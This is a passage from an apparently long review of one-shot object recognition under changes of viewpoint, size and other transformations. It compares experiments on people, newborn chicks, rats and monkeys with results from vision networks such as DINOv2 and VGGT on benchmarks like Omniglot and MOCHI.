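Biederman and Gerhardstein expected invariance only when an object divides into geons, those geons distinguish it from the alternatives, and both views show the same geons. They themselves found, as Peissig (2000) reports, that people took significantly longer after a 45-degree turn that revealed new parts than after one that did not.

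Hayward and Tarr (1997), in *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition*, met all three conditions and still found that recognition became slower and less accurate as the viewpoint changed. The two sides then argued about how large such effects were and what caused them. Biederman and Bar (1999), in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, put the slowdown in later experiments by Tarr and colleagues at rates between 750 and 3,600 degrees per second, which is 25 to 120 milliseconds for a 90-degree turn.

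The two camps' results may have differed because they had mostly tested different objects. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, point out that researchers had no quantitative measure for comparing how much the appearance of different sets of objects depended on viewpoint. Bülthoff and colleagues mention an experiment by Farah in which people had great difficulty recognising bent wires from new angles, but were far more accurate when a smooth clay surface filled in the same wires.

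### Making the differences equal before turning the object

Biederman and Bar removed one source of this difficulty by making metric and non-accidental differences equally easy to see before any rotation. They designed twelve unfamiliar two-part objects and made several altered versions of each. Some versions had a metric change, such as a longer part, and others had a non-accidental change, such as a curved cylinder in place of a straight one.

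Ten people compared the originals with the altered versions from the same viewpoint. Biederman and Bar used their answers to pick one metric and one non-accidental alteration per object so that, on average, people detected both kinds equally well. Each kind had an error rate of 20.0% and a response time of 774 milliseconds. For six of the twelve objects, the two kinds were also equally detectable from a second viewpoint, and the main results come from those six.

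Other people then compared objects across the two viewpoints, which were 57 degrees apart on average. The first object appeared for 400 milliseconds and the second for 300, each followed by a patterned image to cut off further viewing. Nobody had practised with the objects or knew what kind of difference to expect.

The second object always appeared in a new place on the screen. Without that shift, an identical object at the same viewpoint would produce no visible change, and people could answer "same" without recognising anything. This would make the condition without rotation too easy and exaggerate the robustness gap.

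When people met each pair for the first time, rotation increased errors by 3.3 percentage points on non-accidental differences and by 46.2 points, to 59.5%, on metric differences. The two increases are 2 and 44 points in Biederman's later review. According to the review, the metric alterations changed the images slightly more than the non-accidental ones did, by a measure modelled on early visual processing, so people were not just responding to the amount of change in the picture.

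The 59.5% error rate, which Biederman and Bar describe as below-chance performance, counts only the trials on which the objects differed. On those trials the errors were "same" answers, and people rarely answered "different" when the objects were identical. The measure d′ takes this preference for "same" into account. The table gives the average error rates for all trials with the six objects, and a rough d′ calculated from them.

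| Pair of objects | Errors, same viewpoint | Errors, after rotation | d′, same viewpoint | d′, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 11.7% | 11.4% | – | – |
| Non-accidental difference | 20.0% | 22.9% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Metric difference | 13.3% | 65.4% | 2.3 | 0.8 |

By this calculation, rotation reduced people's ability to detect metric differences by about two thirds but hardly changed their ability to detect non-accidental differences. Before rotation, the ten people in this group had found metric differences slightly easier to detect, so the larger drop was not because those differences were harder to begin with.

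This equality disappeared in a second experiment, in which 40 people compared the same objects without knowing whether the next one would be turned. They missed more than half of the metric differences even when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 25 to 30% of the non-accidental ones. Biederman and Bar suggest that metric comparisons need more attention. If so, how much a transformation hurts people's performance depends partly on whether they expect it.

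These results explain much of the earlier disagreement, since bent paper clips differ from one another mainly in the angles between their segments. In an earlier experiment, Biederman and Bar found that people often judged a rotated clip to be a different one when the rotation produced a new feature, such as an arrow-shaped corner. When two different clips shared such features, people mistook them for the same clip up to 88% of the time.

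Biederman and Bar chose angles that kept the same parts identifiable in both views, so their experiment provides little evidence about newly visible surfaces. They accept that a person who has seen only the front of a house has to learn what the back looks like. By 2000, according to Biederman and Bar, Hayward and Tarr had given up the idea that people mentally rotate objects to recognise them. The remaining dispute was whether the small drops in performance when objects with distinctive parts were seen from a new angle came from stored views or from parts that are harder to make out at some angles.

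The original pot trial is a difficult case under this division because the distractor differs by a metric property, a slightly higher spout, and the pots are rotated by 60 degrees. People might do better on it than on a same-different question because they choose between two pots, so a preference for answering "same" cannot affect the result. They would probably still find it much harder than telling a straight spout from a curved one.

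### From one shape to a category

In these experiments, each answer was right or wrong. When people learn a category from one example, their answers can't be scored this way, because one example does not determine which other shapes belong to the category. Experimenters can instead measure how much people agree with each other.

In *One-shot categorization of novel object classes in humans*, Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2019) collected online answers from 500 people about 20 invented classes of object. People compared each new object with either one example or 16. Their answers depended systematically on how many examples they saw and how much those examples varied.

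The researchers then compared people's answers with those of two models, one that combined more than 100 measurements of shape and AlexNet, an early image network. With 16 examples, both models matched people's answers without any adjustment, but with one example they did so only when the researchers weighted the features differently for each object. Morgenstern and colleagues infer that people who have a single example actively pick out what is unusual about it. The evidence is indirect, because adjustable weights make almost any model fit better.

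*One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* (Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence. People saw one unfamiliar flat shape at a time and were asked to draw new members of the same category. Their drawings varied far more than copies would, yet people largely agreed on which features were most distinctive and tended to keep them in their drawings. When the researchers swapped the distinctive parts of two objects, the objects appeared to swap categories.

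Like Miller and colleagues' method for handwriting, people in the drawing task had to rely on knowledge of variation gained elsewhere, but they applied it unevenly, changing some parts of a shape freely and preserving others. Replacing a pot's one odd handle might therefore change what kind of pot it appears to be more than an equally large change to its plain rim would.

### Which changes people tolerate

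After one exposure, adults lose little accuracy when a flat shape changes size, and tilting it causes few errors. Turning a solid object also has little effect when a visible, non-accidental feature still identifies it. Accuracy clearly falls when small shapes appear away from the centre of gaze, when turned objects differ from each other only in their proportions or angles, or when turning an object reveals new parts.

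The experiments do not support a finer ranking of the transformations. They differed in the shapes used, such as Korean letters and wire objects, as well as in the transformation, and the groups were often as small as ten people. A finer ranking would require testing the same people on the same objects across several transformations, as in Lee and DiCarlo's later tests of human learning.

Brief exposures may also make people look less capable than they are. Biederman and Bar found that rotation impaired performance less when objects were shown for longer, and in everyday life people can look for seconds and move around an object. The short delay between the two pictures may instead make people look more capable. It was about two seconds or less in the letter and two-part object experiments, so we can infer little from them about how well people would recognise an object the next day, and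 even less about a face or a worn object years later.

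## Experiments on chicks, rats and monkeys

The people in these experiments had spent years looking at other objects before they saw the new ones. Finding out how much that experience matters requires an observer that has seen no objects before the test.

Newly hatched chicks come closest to test subjects with no experience of how an object's appearance changes as it moves. They can explore and feed without a parent, so researchers can control every object they see from the moment they hatch. Young monkeys, rats and pigeons need parental care, so before any experiment begins, they could learn how appearances change by watching a parent turn or approach.

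### The chamber and the two-screen test

In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) hatched ten chicks in darkness and put each in its own 66 cm by 42 cm chamber. Each end wall had a monitor, and the pictures on these monitors were the only objects in the chamber. The researchers fed the chicks grain, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape, and used night-vision goggles to care for them in the dark.

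Chicks become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. This behavior, called imprinting, lets researchers test recognition without training or rewards. The critical period for imprinting ends within about a week, so later tests hardly change what the chick has learned about its object.

Testing took place in the second week. One monitor showed the imprinted object and the other an unfamiliar object of similar size, colour and movement. A camera recorded the chick's position nine times a second. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the imprinted object than near the unfamiliar one, so chance performance was 50%.

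In an experiment by Wood (2013), 35 chicks spent their first week with one virtual object, which turned smoothly back and forth through 60 degrees. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee et al., 2024) reports that the chicks recognised the object from the familiar range of views and from all 11 new ranges.

### Three images of one object

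For their 2015 experiment, Wood and Wood reduced the object to three images, one from the front and one from 15 degrees to each side. The display switched images once a second. The tests then showed the object turned up to 60 degrees sideways and tilted up to 60 degrees up or down.

Each chick had 189 test trials, and the chicks averaged 59% correct, or 0.18 when corrected for chance. Six of the ten scored above chance, or five with the familiar views excluded. All ten had imprinted on their object, so some chicks were attached to it but did not reliably recognise it from a new angle.

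The successful chicks did more than match pictures. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the front, as in the learned images, so it often resembled those images more than the imprinted object did. A model that compared pixels chose correctly for only 20% of the test views, and a model of early visual processing did so for 28%.

A weakness of this design is that only the imprinted object appeared from a new angle, so a chick that simply preferred novelty would have scored well. Wood and Wood checked the trials in which the imprinted object appeared from its familiar views, and the chicks clearly preferred it. This rules out a general preference for novelty, but not a preference for slightly altered versions of a familiar object. In a later experiment on backgrounds, the researchers turned both objects by the same angle, and chicks still succeeded.

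The chicks preferred the imprinted object less strongly when its views were new. Wood and Wood's statistical estimates imply that, of their time at the two screens, the chicks spent about 68% with the imprinted object when its views were familiar and 57% when they were new. That is a robustness gap of 11 percentage points, measured in time instead of accuracy.

Wood and Wood found no further decline as the object tilted farther from its learned position, and they contrast this with adult humans, who do worse as the angle grows. But the chicks' scores on new views were so close to chance that a decline would have been hard to detect. The chicks also did worse when the tilt left less of the object visible, which fits evidence from humans that hidden parts matter.

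The result is hard to reconcile with theories that rely on knowledge of other objects. Anselmi and colleagues' approach to rotation in depth needs stored examples of similar objects turning, and these chicks had seen no other objects except perhaps their own wings and feet. Their tolerance must have come from the built-in structure of their visual system, from the one object's small movements, or from both. The object was an image on a flat screen, so walking around the chamber changed the image's size and slant but could not reveal a hidden surface.

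In *Face recognition in newly hatched chicks at the onset of vision*, chicks distinguished the first face they had seen from most unfamiliar faces and were sensitive to changes in a face's age, gender and orientation. This is good evidence that chicks can tell faces apart, but it does not show that they would recognise one person at two ages.

### Experience that does not help

The chicks in the 2015 experiment did significantly worse than the 2013 chicks, which had seen 72 different images. The two experiments also differed in the range of views and the smoothness of the movement, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

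The speed of an object's movement also matters. In another experiment by Wood and Wood, chicks raised with a slowly rotating object recognised it from new viewpoints and at new speeds. Wood and Wood (2024) report in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* that chicks raised with fast-moving objects did not. They also describe smooth movement as necessary, but half of the 2015 chicks recognised new views after seeing only abrupt jumps. Smooth movement therefore seems to help without being essential for every chick.

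The 2024 experiments compared chicks raised with ordinary shaded objects and chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects. In the first experiment, the object turned through 60 degrees, and each chick had 168 test trials. All 11 chicks in the shaded group recognised their object. The 12 chicks in the line-drawing group performed at chance on average after more than 100 hours with the drawing.

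Results varied around that average. Four of the 12 chicks individually scored above chance, and the six raised with one of the two drawings did so on average. In a second experiment, the object turned through a full circle, so the chicks saw six times as many views. All ten chicks in the shaded group then recognised the object from a new axis of rotation, but only one of the ten in the line-drawing group did.

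Weak attachment could explain part of this failure, since the chicks imprinted less strongly on the drawings in both experiments. Wood and Wood therefore ran a third experiment with flat red shapes, either filled in or drawn in outline. Chicks imprinted equally strongly on both kinds. Eight of 12 chicks preferred the familiar filled shapes to new ones, but only one of 10 preferred the familiar outlines.

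The third experiment did not involve new viewpoints, so the problem with line drawings seems to come before any difficulty with transformations. These chicks showed little sign of having learned the shape. However, a lack of preference is weaker evidence than a preference because, as Wood and Wood point out, the chicks may have seen the difference between two drawings but treated both as the same kind of thing.

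Wood and Wood cite an experiment in which adult pigeons recognised line drawings of objects rotated in depth after seeing only one orientation. Unlike the chicks, those pigeons had already seen many real objects. An adult animal's success with a new drawing may therefore depend on earlier experience with surfaces.

### Training networks on what a chick sees

Because the chamber is simple, researchers can simulate nearly everything a chick might see in it and train a network on the simulated images. They call the simulation a digital twin. Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the 2013 chamber in a video-game engine, moved a simulated chick around it and recorded the view from its head. They trained convolutional networks on 10,000 of these images without labels.

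Such a network produces only embeddings, so to test whether it could distinguish the two objects, Pandey and colleagues froze it and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. They trained the classifier with labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of views and tested it on the twelfth. Networks with 18 layers scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, depending on the training method.

They also compared networks before and after training. SimCLR, the method in two rows of the table, trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. The smallest network instead learned to give similar embeddings to views that occurred close together in time.

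| Network | Untrained | Trained on chamber images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from successive views | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about how images are organised than convolutional networks do, so researchers often expect them to need more data. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained transformers on 80,000 images from the simulated chamber. With the same kind of classifier, their main transformer matched or outperformed the chicks. A second type of transformer matched the chicks. A convolutional network outperformed the main transformer by 7.3% and the second by 19.6%.

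These scores do not show that the networks learned as the chicks did, because the classifier was given labelled examples of both objects from nearly every angle, while a chick had seen one object from one range of angles. With this help, even a 34-layer network with random connections scored 76.1%, as the table shows.

Pandey and colleagues also found that networks trained on video from cameras people wore in everyday life generally did about as well as those trained in the virtual chamber. The network therefore did not need experience of the particular object, since the classifier could learn about it later.

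The transformers in the 2023 study still did about as well as the chicks when the classifier learned from only one range of views, although the classifier again had labelled images of both objects. In the test closest to the chick's task, which used no labels, Pandey and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the imprinted object from the network's embeddings, then measured its error in reconstructing each object from the various views.

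The convolutional network and three of the four transformers had smaller errors for the imprinted object, but the difference, though reliable, was small. If the convolutional network's errors followed a normal distribution, choosing whichever of two images had the smaller error would be right about 57% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the chicks' scores, because a chick had 20 minutes to choose on each trial. But it suggests that much of the networks' apparent skill depended on labels.

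The networks and the chicks tended to do worse on the same views. Across the 12 ranges of views, nearly all the networks that learned from successive images matched the chicks' average pattern of scores at least as well as a typical chick did. This similarity is better evidence than the overall scores that the networks and chicks recognise the objects in the same way, but it comes from only two objects.

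### Giving the network a body

In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) removed the labelled classifier by letting the network control a simulated chick. They compared these artificial chicks with 35 real ones from an earlier experiment by Wood and Wood. Each real chick had spent five days with one object rotating in front of one background picture. The tests combined familiar and new backgrounds with turns of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the two objects in each trial always appeared at the same angle.

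The real chicks preferred the familiar object on every type of background and at every angle. The artificial chicks received a reward for keeping the object large in their field of view, and almost all of them learned to approach it. But when the familiar and unfamiliar objects both had the familiar background, or both had new backgrounds, the basic artificial chicks chose at random. They had learned to approach the background along with the object.

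Larger networks, a form of memory and ten times as much training did not solve the problem. Neither did networks already trained on large image collections, such as DINOv2 and Segment Anything. Garimella and colleagues found that parts of these networks did separate the object from the background, and they suggest that the artificial chicks did not learn which of the available features to use.

This helps to explain why the two kinds of digital twin gave such different results. A classifier is trained with labels that indicate which differences matter, whereas the artificial chick had to learn them from a reward it could earn without distinguishing the object from anything else. The real chicks faced a similar problem and solved it. Garimella and colleagues suggest that movement helped the chicks, because an object moves separately from its background, but their attempts to give the networks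 motion signals did not work.

### Rats and the risk of simple cues

The objects in the main chick experiments came from research on adult rats. Zoccolan and colleagues (2009) trained rats to distinguish two objects at some sizes and angles, and the rats then recognised the objects in new combinations of size and angle. Because the training included many transformed images, the experiment tests whether rats can extend a range of known appearances, not whether they can generalise from one image.

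It is also unclear how the rats recognized the images. Vinken and Op de Beeck later compared the rats' results with the layers of an image network, where early layers respond to simple features and later ones to more complex combinations. *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (Schnell, Leemans and colleagues, 2023) reports that the early and middle layers matched the rats' performance best. Recognition that looks sophisticated may therefore depend on fairly simple features.

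Schnell and colleagues designed an experiment to check for this. They trained rats to touch one of two objects on a screen. Both had three small spheres attached to a body, but the correct object had a concave body and a straight row of spheres, while the distractor had a convex body and a slanted row. The rats learned first from one pair of images, then from pairs with small transformations. Eleven rats completed the tests, and 45 people did an online version.

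The tests used larger changes in orientation, size, position and lighting. On most trials with new images, the rats received rewards at random, so they could not learn the right answers from the rewards. The table gives the average scores, with the training scores for comparison.

| Observer | Training images | New test images | Test score corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 77.8% | 62.3% | 0.25 |
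| People | 92.9% | 94.3% | 0.89 |

Rats lost about 15 percentage points on the new images, while people lost none. When the objects turned about all three axes at once, the rats scored 58.6%, still above chance.

Schnell and colleagues then used AlexNet to choose pairs of images that its early layers classified badly and its later layers classified well, and other pairs with the reverse pattern. Rats scored 56.5% on the first kind and 64.8% on the second, while people did better on the first kind. The two species also found different pairs difficult. The correlation between their scores was 0.18, compared with a maximum of about 0.60 given the reliability of the data.

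Brightness partly explains the difference. Across image pairs, it correlated at 0.39 with the rats' success but at −0.12 with people's. The rats were not relying on brightness alone, since they still chose correctly more often than not when the usual difference in brightness disappeared or reversed. Rats also see less sharply than people, and the editors called the effect of this unclear in their assessment published with the paper. Blurred vision could make an animal depend on coarse features even if its brain could use finer ones.

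The same risk applies to tests of models. If the correct pot is usually darker than the distractor, a model can score well when the viewing angle changes without recognising the pot's shape.

### Monkeys trained on one view

The monkey experiments more closely resemble the bent paper clip experiments on people. In the 1990s Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to recognise unfamiliar computer-generated objects, including wire-like ones, from a single view. The monkeys did worse as the object was rotated away from that view and failed beyond about 40 degrees. After training on three views 120 degrees apart around one axis, they could often recognise the object at any rotation about that axis.

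This looks like example-based invariance. Chicks succeeded after turns of 60 degrees, while the monkeys' limit was about 40 degrees, but the tasks were too different to show that chicks have better vision. The monkeys saw wire objects, which people also find hard to recognize when turned, whereas the chicks saw solid objects and needed only to prefer one of two screens.

### How much each animal saw

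An animal shown only "one object" or "one view" can still spend a very long time looking at it. By contrast, Han and colleagues' participants saw a Korean letter for 33 milliseconds before comparing it with another. The table gives rough totals for the animals. The chick figures are upper limits because the birds slept for part of the time.

| Experiment | What the animal learned from | Length of exposure | Rewarded trials |
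|---|---|---|---|
| Wood (2013), chicks | One object, 60-degree range | One week, about 100,000 back-and-forth turns | None |
| Wood and Wood (2015), chicks | One object, three images | One week, about 600,000 changes of image | None |
| Wood and Wood (2024), first line-drawing experiment | One drawing, 60-degree range | More than 100 hours | None |
| Garimella and colleagues, real chicks | One object, full rotation, one background | Five days, about 29,000 rotations | None |
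| Schnell and colleagues, rats, first stage only | Two objects, one image of each | About nine daily sessions | Up to about 860 |

The 2015 chicks had even more exposure than the table shows. They saw their familiar images again during the rest periods between tests, which added about 100 hours over the second week. Their scores did not improve from day to day, so this extra time probably made little difference.

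The number of images on the screen also understates what the chick saw, because each step or turn of the head changed the view. Assuming that the brain takes in about ten images a second, Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal gets about 3 million images in its first week. The 80,000 images in their larger training sets represent roughly four hours of a chick's life, including sleep.

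The rats in Schnell and colleagues' study went on to complete about 100 daily sessions each, with up to 100 trials per session. The monkeys in Logothetis and colleagues' study also learned through training, so they saw their single view more than once.

None of these experiments therefore shows one-shot recognition in the sense of the pot trial, where an observer sees one photograph once. The chick experiments give the strongest support for a related claim, that an animal can learn to recognise new views of an object without experience of other objects. Garimella and colleagues call the chicks' task "one-shot" in this sense. The rats generalised to some extent after extensive training, but the monkeys trained on one view of a difficult object generalised only narrowly.

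## People and models tested on the same unfamiliar objects

The fairest way to compare people with models is to give both the same trials with the same objects. Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, was for several years the best-known test that allowed this. Yu and colleagues tested their rubber-sheet model on it.

### Omniglot and new handwriting

Omniglot has 50 alphabets. A model may first learn from 30 of them, which contain 964 characters, and the test uses ten of the others. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) describes the task, in which the observer sees a reference character and has to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet, all written by one other person.

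Ordinary networks made far more errors than people (4.5%) or BPL (3.3%). *The Omniglot challenge* reports error rates of 13.5% for a simple convolutional network and 13.7% for a prototypical network, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average embedding, as the learner in Sorscher and colleagues' theory does.

Other researchers had reported a 4.0% error rate for prototypical networks, but on an easier version of the test. Its characters came from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and the network trained on 4,800 kinds of character instead of 964. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), most published work on Omniglot used this easier version. The prototypical network's error rate was 6.0% with a similarly enlarged training set but the original, harder choice of characters. Most of the improvement therefore seems to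 have come from the extra training characters.

Three quarters of the 4,800 characters were copies of the others rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and each copy counted as a new character. A network trained this way learns to treat a rotated character as a different one. That can make sense for handwriting, where a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, but the pot trial requires recognizing a turned object as the same object.

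The prototypical network's accuracy also depended on training with many alphabets. With only five, its error rate rose to about 30%, while BPL's stayed near 4%. Few people can read 30 alphabets, so training on five is closer to human experience.

It is hard to tell from Omniglot which transformations an observer tolerates, because nobody controlled how the two handwritten copies differ. The second writer may slant the character, stretch it, join two strokes or make a mistake, in any combination. Omniglot also has no condition in which the handwriting stays the same, so the robustness gap cannot be calculated. When someone picks the wrong character, it could be because of a careless copy or a very similar distractor.

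### One image of each object, then nine kinds of change

In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) controlled how the images changed. They generated 64 unfamiliar solid objects by computer and randomly grouped them into 32 pairs. For each object, they rendered one greyscale reference image that showed it centred on a plain background and facing in a random direction.

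In each trial, one of the two objects appeared for about 200 milliseconds, and the participant pressed F or J to say which it was. A green tick or a black cross then showed whether the answer was right. Nobody told participants which key belonged to which object, so the first answer was a guess. Over the first ten trials, they saw each of the two reference images five times. The next ten trials included eight transformed test images, and the reference images returned on trials 15 and 20 to check attention and memory. 170 people completed 2,547 of these sessions.

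The test images were altered in nine ways, each at four strengths. The last column shows where people outscored all of the best models, meaning the 1% of models that came closest to human behaviour in a separate learning experiment.

| Change | Strengths | All the best models below people |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Moved 16, 32, 64 or 96 pixels in a 256-pixel image | No such finding |
| Background | 10%, 21%, 46% or 100% replaced by a natural scene | No such finding |
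| Contrast | Multiplied by about 0.16, 0.4, 2.5 or 6.3 | No such finding |
| In-plane rotation | Steps of 45 degrees | No such finding |
| Rotation in depth | Steps of 45 degrees about two axes | No such finding |
| Size | 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 150% of the original | Yes |
| Blur | Radius of 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels | Yes |
| Random noise | Four levels | Yes |
| Deleted pixels | 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the object | Yes |

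People's accuracy was nearly perfect for changes in position, background or contrast and for rotation in the picture plane, no matter how strong the change was. For changes in size, blur and rotation in depth, their accuracy depended on the strength of the change.

The effect of size does not necessarily conflict with the Korean-letter experiment, in which a tenfold change made no clear difference, because Lee and DiCarlo's smallest objects were only about 20 pixels across. Shrinking a shaded solid object that far removes much of the detail that distinguishes it from others, while a letter drawn in a few strokes can still be recognizable.

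The models did worse than people mostly when the image lost information through blur, noise, deleted pixels or shrinking. The best models had no consistent disadvantage when the object was moved or tilted, which removes almost no information. They also had none when the object was rotated in depth, but the objects were paired at random, so many pairs probably differed enough to be told apart by rough shape alone.

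### Two features that may favour people

Lee and DiCarlo adjusted the human scores for lapses of attention and memory, using the trials on which the reference images returned. They assumed that a person who had learned the two images and was paying attention would always recognise them. The adjustment amounts to dividing one chance-corrected accuracy by another:

adjusted score = (corrected accuracy on transformed images) / (corrected accuracy on reference images)

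Suppose people recognise 95% of the repeated reference images and 80% of the transformed ones. The corrected accuracies are 0.90 and 0.60, and the adjusted score is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, which corresponds to a raw accuracy of about 83%.

Lee and DiCarlo made no such adjustment to the models' scores, because they assumed that models do not have lapses. If a model had not fully learned its two reference images after ten trials, it would have scored lower for a reason unrelated to the transformation.

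Feedback also continued throughout the test. By the last trial, an observer had seen up to seven other transformed images and learned the right answer to each, so the later trials tested few-shot recognition. Models received the same feedback, but people may have made better use of it. Lee and DiCarlo averaged over all eight test trials, but the first trial alone would measure one-shot recognition more cleanly.

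### A fixed embedding and a simple rule

Each model had a fixed part and a part that learned. The fixed part was one layer of a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, which turned each picture into an embedding, x. The learning part had a list of weights, w, for each key. It calculated a preference for each key as the dot product of that key's weights and the embedding, and the model pressed the key with the higher preference.

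After the feedback, the model changed its weights by a multiple, β, of the embedding it had just seen:

w ← w + βx

If the model chose F and was right, a positive β made the weights for F more like that embedding, so the next picture with a similar embedding produced a stronger preference for F. Lee and DiCarlo tried seven ways of setting β. In one, β was proportional to the reward minus the preference, so the weights changed more when the reward was further from the preference.

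Combining the seven rules with 344 layers from 19 networks gave 2,408 models. The choice of layer explained 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models matched people, while the choice of rule explained less than 0.1%. Layers near the end of a network matched people best. These results fit Sorscher and colleagues' theory, in which a simple learner's errors depend on the geometry of the embeddings.

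To measure how closely the model matched people, Lee and DiCarlo squared the difference in accuracy between the two in each condition and averaged the squares. They also subtracted a small correction for the limited number of simulations.

Even a perfect model of human behaviour would not score zero, because the human averages come from a limited number of answers. If 50 people each have an 82% chance of being right, their average will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Lee and DiCarlo call the resulting minimum error the noise floor. Taking square roots puts the error and the floor back into units of accuracy:

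| Experiment | Typical error of the best models | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from many views | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| One-shot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The squares of these errors add up, so subtracting the square of the noise floor from the square of the typical error gives an estimate of the square of the real difference. In both experiments, the estimated difference is about 6 percentage points. Every model differed from people by more than chance could explain.

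### People learn faster at first

In the other experiment, 70 people learned to distinguish 64 new pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. There was no fixed reference image, and no picture appeared twice. The object's size, position, orientation and background changed at random from one trial to the next.

People guessed on the first trial and were right 65% of the time on the second, after a single example. Their accuracy reached 87% by the last trial and averaged 82% over all 100 trials. On the hardest tenth of pairs, it averaged about 65%.

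No model matched people's average accuracy over the first five trials. By the last few trials, many models had caught up with people or overtaken them. The most accurate model averaged 88% over the whole experiment, 6 points above the average for people. Five of the 22 people who completed every pair did reliably better than this model, averaging 92%.

Practice could explain part of the early human lead. Participants completed four warm-up pairs, and half then completed at least 61 of the 64 test pairs. The same software generated all the objects, so by the fortieth pair a person had a good idea of how such objects tend to differ. A model started each pair afresh, with an embedding learned from ordinary photographs. Lee and DiCarlo did not model improvement across pairs. Comparing each person's first few pairs with their last few would show how much practice helped.

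The networks were also old by 2023 standards. Lee and DiCarlo chose them because earlier research had linked such networks to the primate visual system. Their results are therefore good evidence about convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, but weak evidence about later encoders (networks that turn pictures into embeddings).

### Three views at once

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested newer encoders on rotation in depth. Its benchmark, MOCHI, has just over 2,000 sets of three images. In most cases, the task is to find the odd one out among two views of one object and one view of another. In a second version, one image is the sample and the task is to choose which of the other two matches it, as in the pot trial.

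The objects range from chairs and lamps to computer-generated abstract shapes. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials. After correction for chance, people scored 78%, and the best model, DINOv2-Giant, scored 44%. If every trial had three options, those scores would correspond to raw accuracies of about 85% and 63%. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, scored between 23% and 33%. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures, performed at chance.

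Larger models did better within some families, but size alone did not close the gap. DINOv2-Giant has about thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest DINOv2 model in the study but scored only about 11 points higher.

These results came from a method that favored the models. The simplest way to get a model's answer is to pick the image whose embedding is least similar to the other two, but Bonnen and colleagues found that a small trained classifier did better. For each condition, such as chairs, they trained the classifier to use the difference between two images' embeddings to judge whether the objects were the same. The classifier learned from other sets of images in that condition, whereas people had only a few practice trials.

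The trained classifier may explain some of the models' better results. DINOv2 came close to people on greyscale animals and aeroplanes pasted onto random backgrounds, but each of those conditions had only eight objects, so the classifier had probably trained on many of the objects it later compared.

The gap between models and people depended heavily on how closely the distractor resembled the target. DINOv2 also came close to people when the two objects looked quite different, including when both were unfamiliar. In several conditions with very similar objects, the models fell to chance while people remained fairly accurate. An average over all conditions therefore depends on how many difficult distractors the benchmark includes.

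Viewing time also mattered. People could look at an odd-one-out display for up to ten seconds, and they took longer on the sets that DINOv2 did poorly on. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw the images for less than 100 milliseconds did only about as well as vision models. The longer viewing time may explain why the gap on rotated objects was so wide here, while Lee and DiCarlo, who showed each image for 200 milliseconds, did not find a gap for all of their best models. The two studies also used different distractors, which may explain part of the difference.

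### A model that learns from several views

The 2026 study by Bonnen and colleagues tested VGGT on the same benchmark. VGGT processes several pictures of one scene together, whereas most encoders process each picture separately. It learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each visible point is. Nothing in its design specifies how solid objects look from different sides.

VGGT, which had no training on the benchmark's trials, had a corrected score of 83.0%, compared with 78.9% for people and 28.5% for DINOv2-Large. VGGT uses DINOv2-Large for its first stage of processing, so the difference between the two models' scores indicates how much the later stages add.

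The difference in accuracy between VGGT and people was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but this does not show that they are equally accurate. A rough calculation from the published figures puts VGGT's accuracy between 1 point below and 9 points above people's.

To get an answer from VGGT, the researchers used its confidence. Along with the depth at each pixel, VGGT estimates how reliable its prediction is. During training, it tries to make the following quantity as small as possible, where e is the error in the predicted depth, s is the confidence and α is a constant. (The full formula also has a term for differences between neighbouring pixels.)

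s × e − α log s

High confidence increases the loss when the error is large, but lowering the confidence raises the second term. For a given error e, the best confidence is s = α/e, so a pixel with half the expected error should get twice the confidence.

The researchers gave VGGT the images of each trial two at a time. If both showed the same object, VGGT should match points between them and be more confident about depth. Suppose the average confidence is 9 for two views of one pot, and 5 and 4 when each of those views is paired with an image of a different pot. Averaged over their two pairs, the three images then score 7, 6.5 and 4.5, and the different pot is the odd one out because its score is lowest. With three images, this always gives the same answer as rejecting the image left out of the most confident pair.

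The method could fail when one view is difficult for another reason. A pot photographed from directly above might give low confidence in any pair, so the method would tend to pick it as the odd one out.

### Shared errors and response times

Bonnen and colleagues also measured the margin between VGGT's confidence in the pair it chose and its confidence in the other two pairs, and sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People's accuracy rose from 63.0% in the group with the smallest margin to 92.5% in the group with the largest, and the correlation across groups was 0.83. Trials that were difficult for VGGT therefore tended to be difficult for people too.

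For each trial, the researchers also found the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers at which the features of the three images gave the right answer and continued to do so in all later layers. People took longer on trials that VGGT solved in later layers. Across groups of trials, people's average response times ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds and had a correlation of 0.80 with the layer at which VGGT solved the trials.

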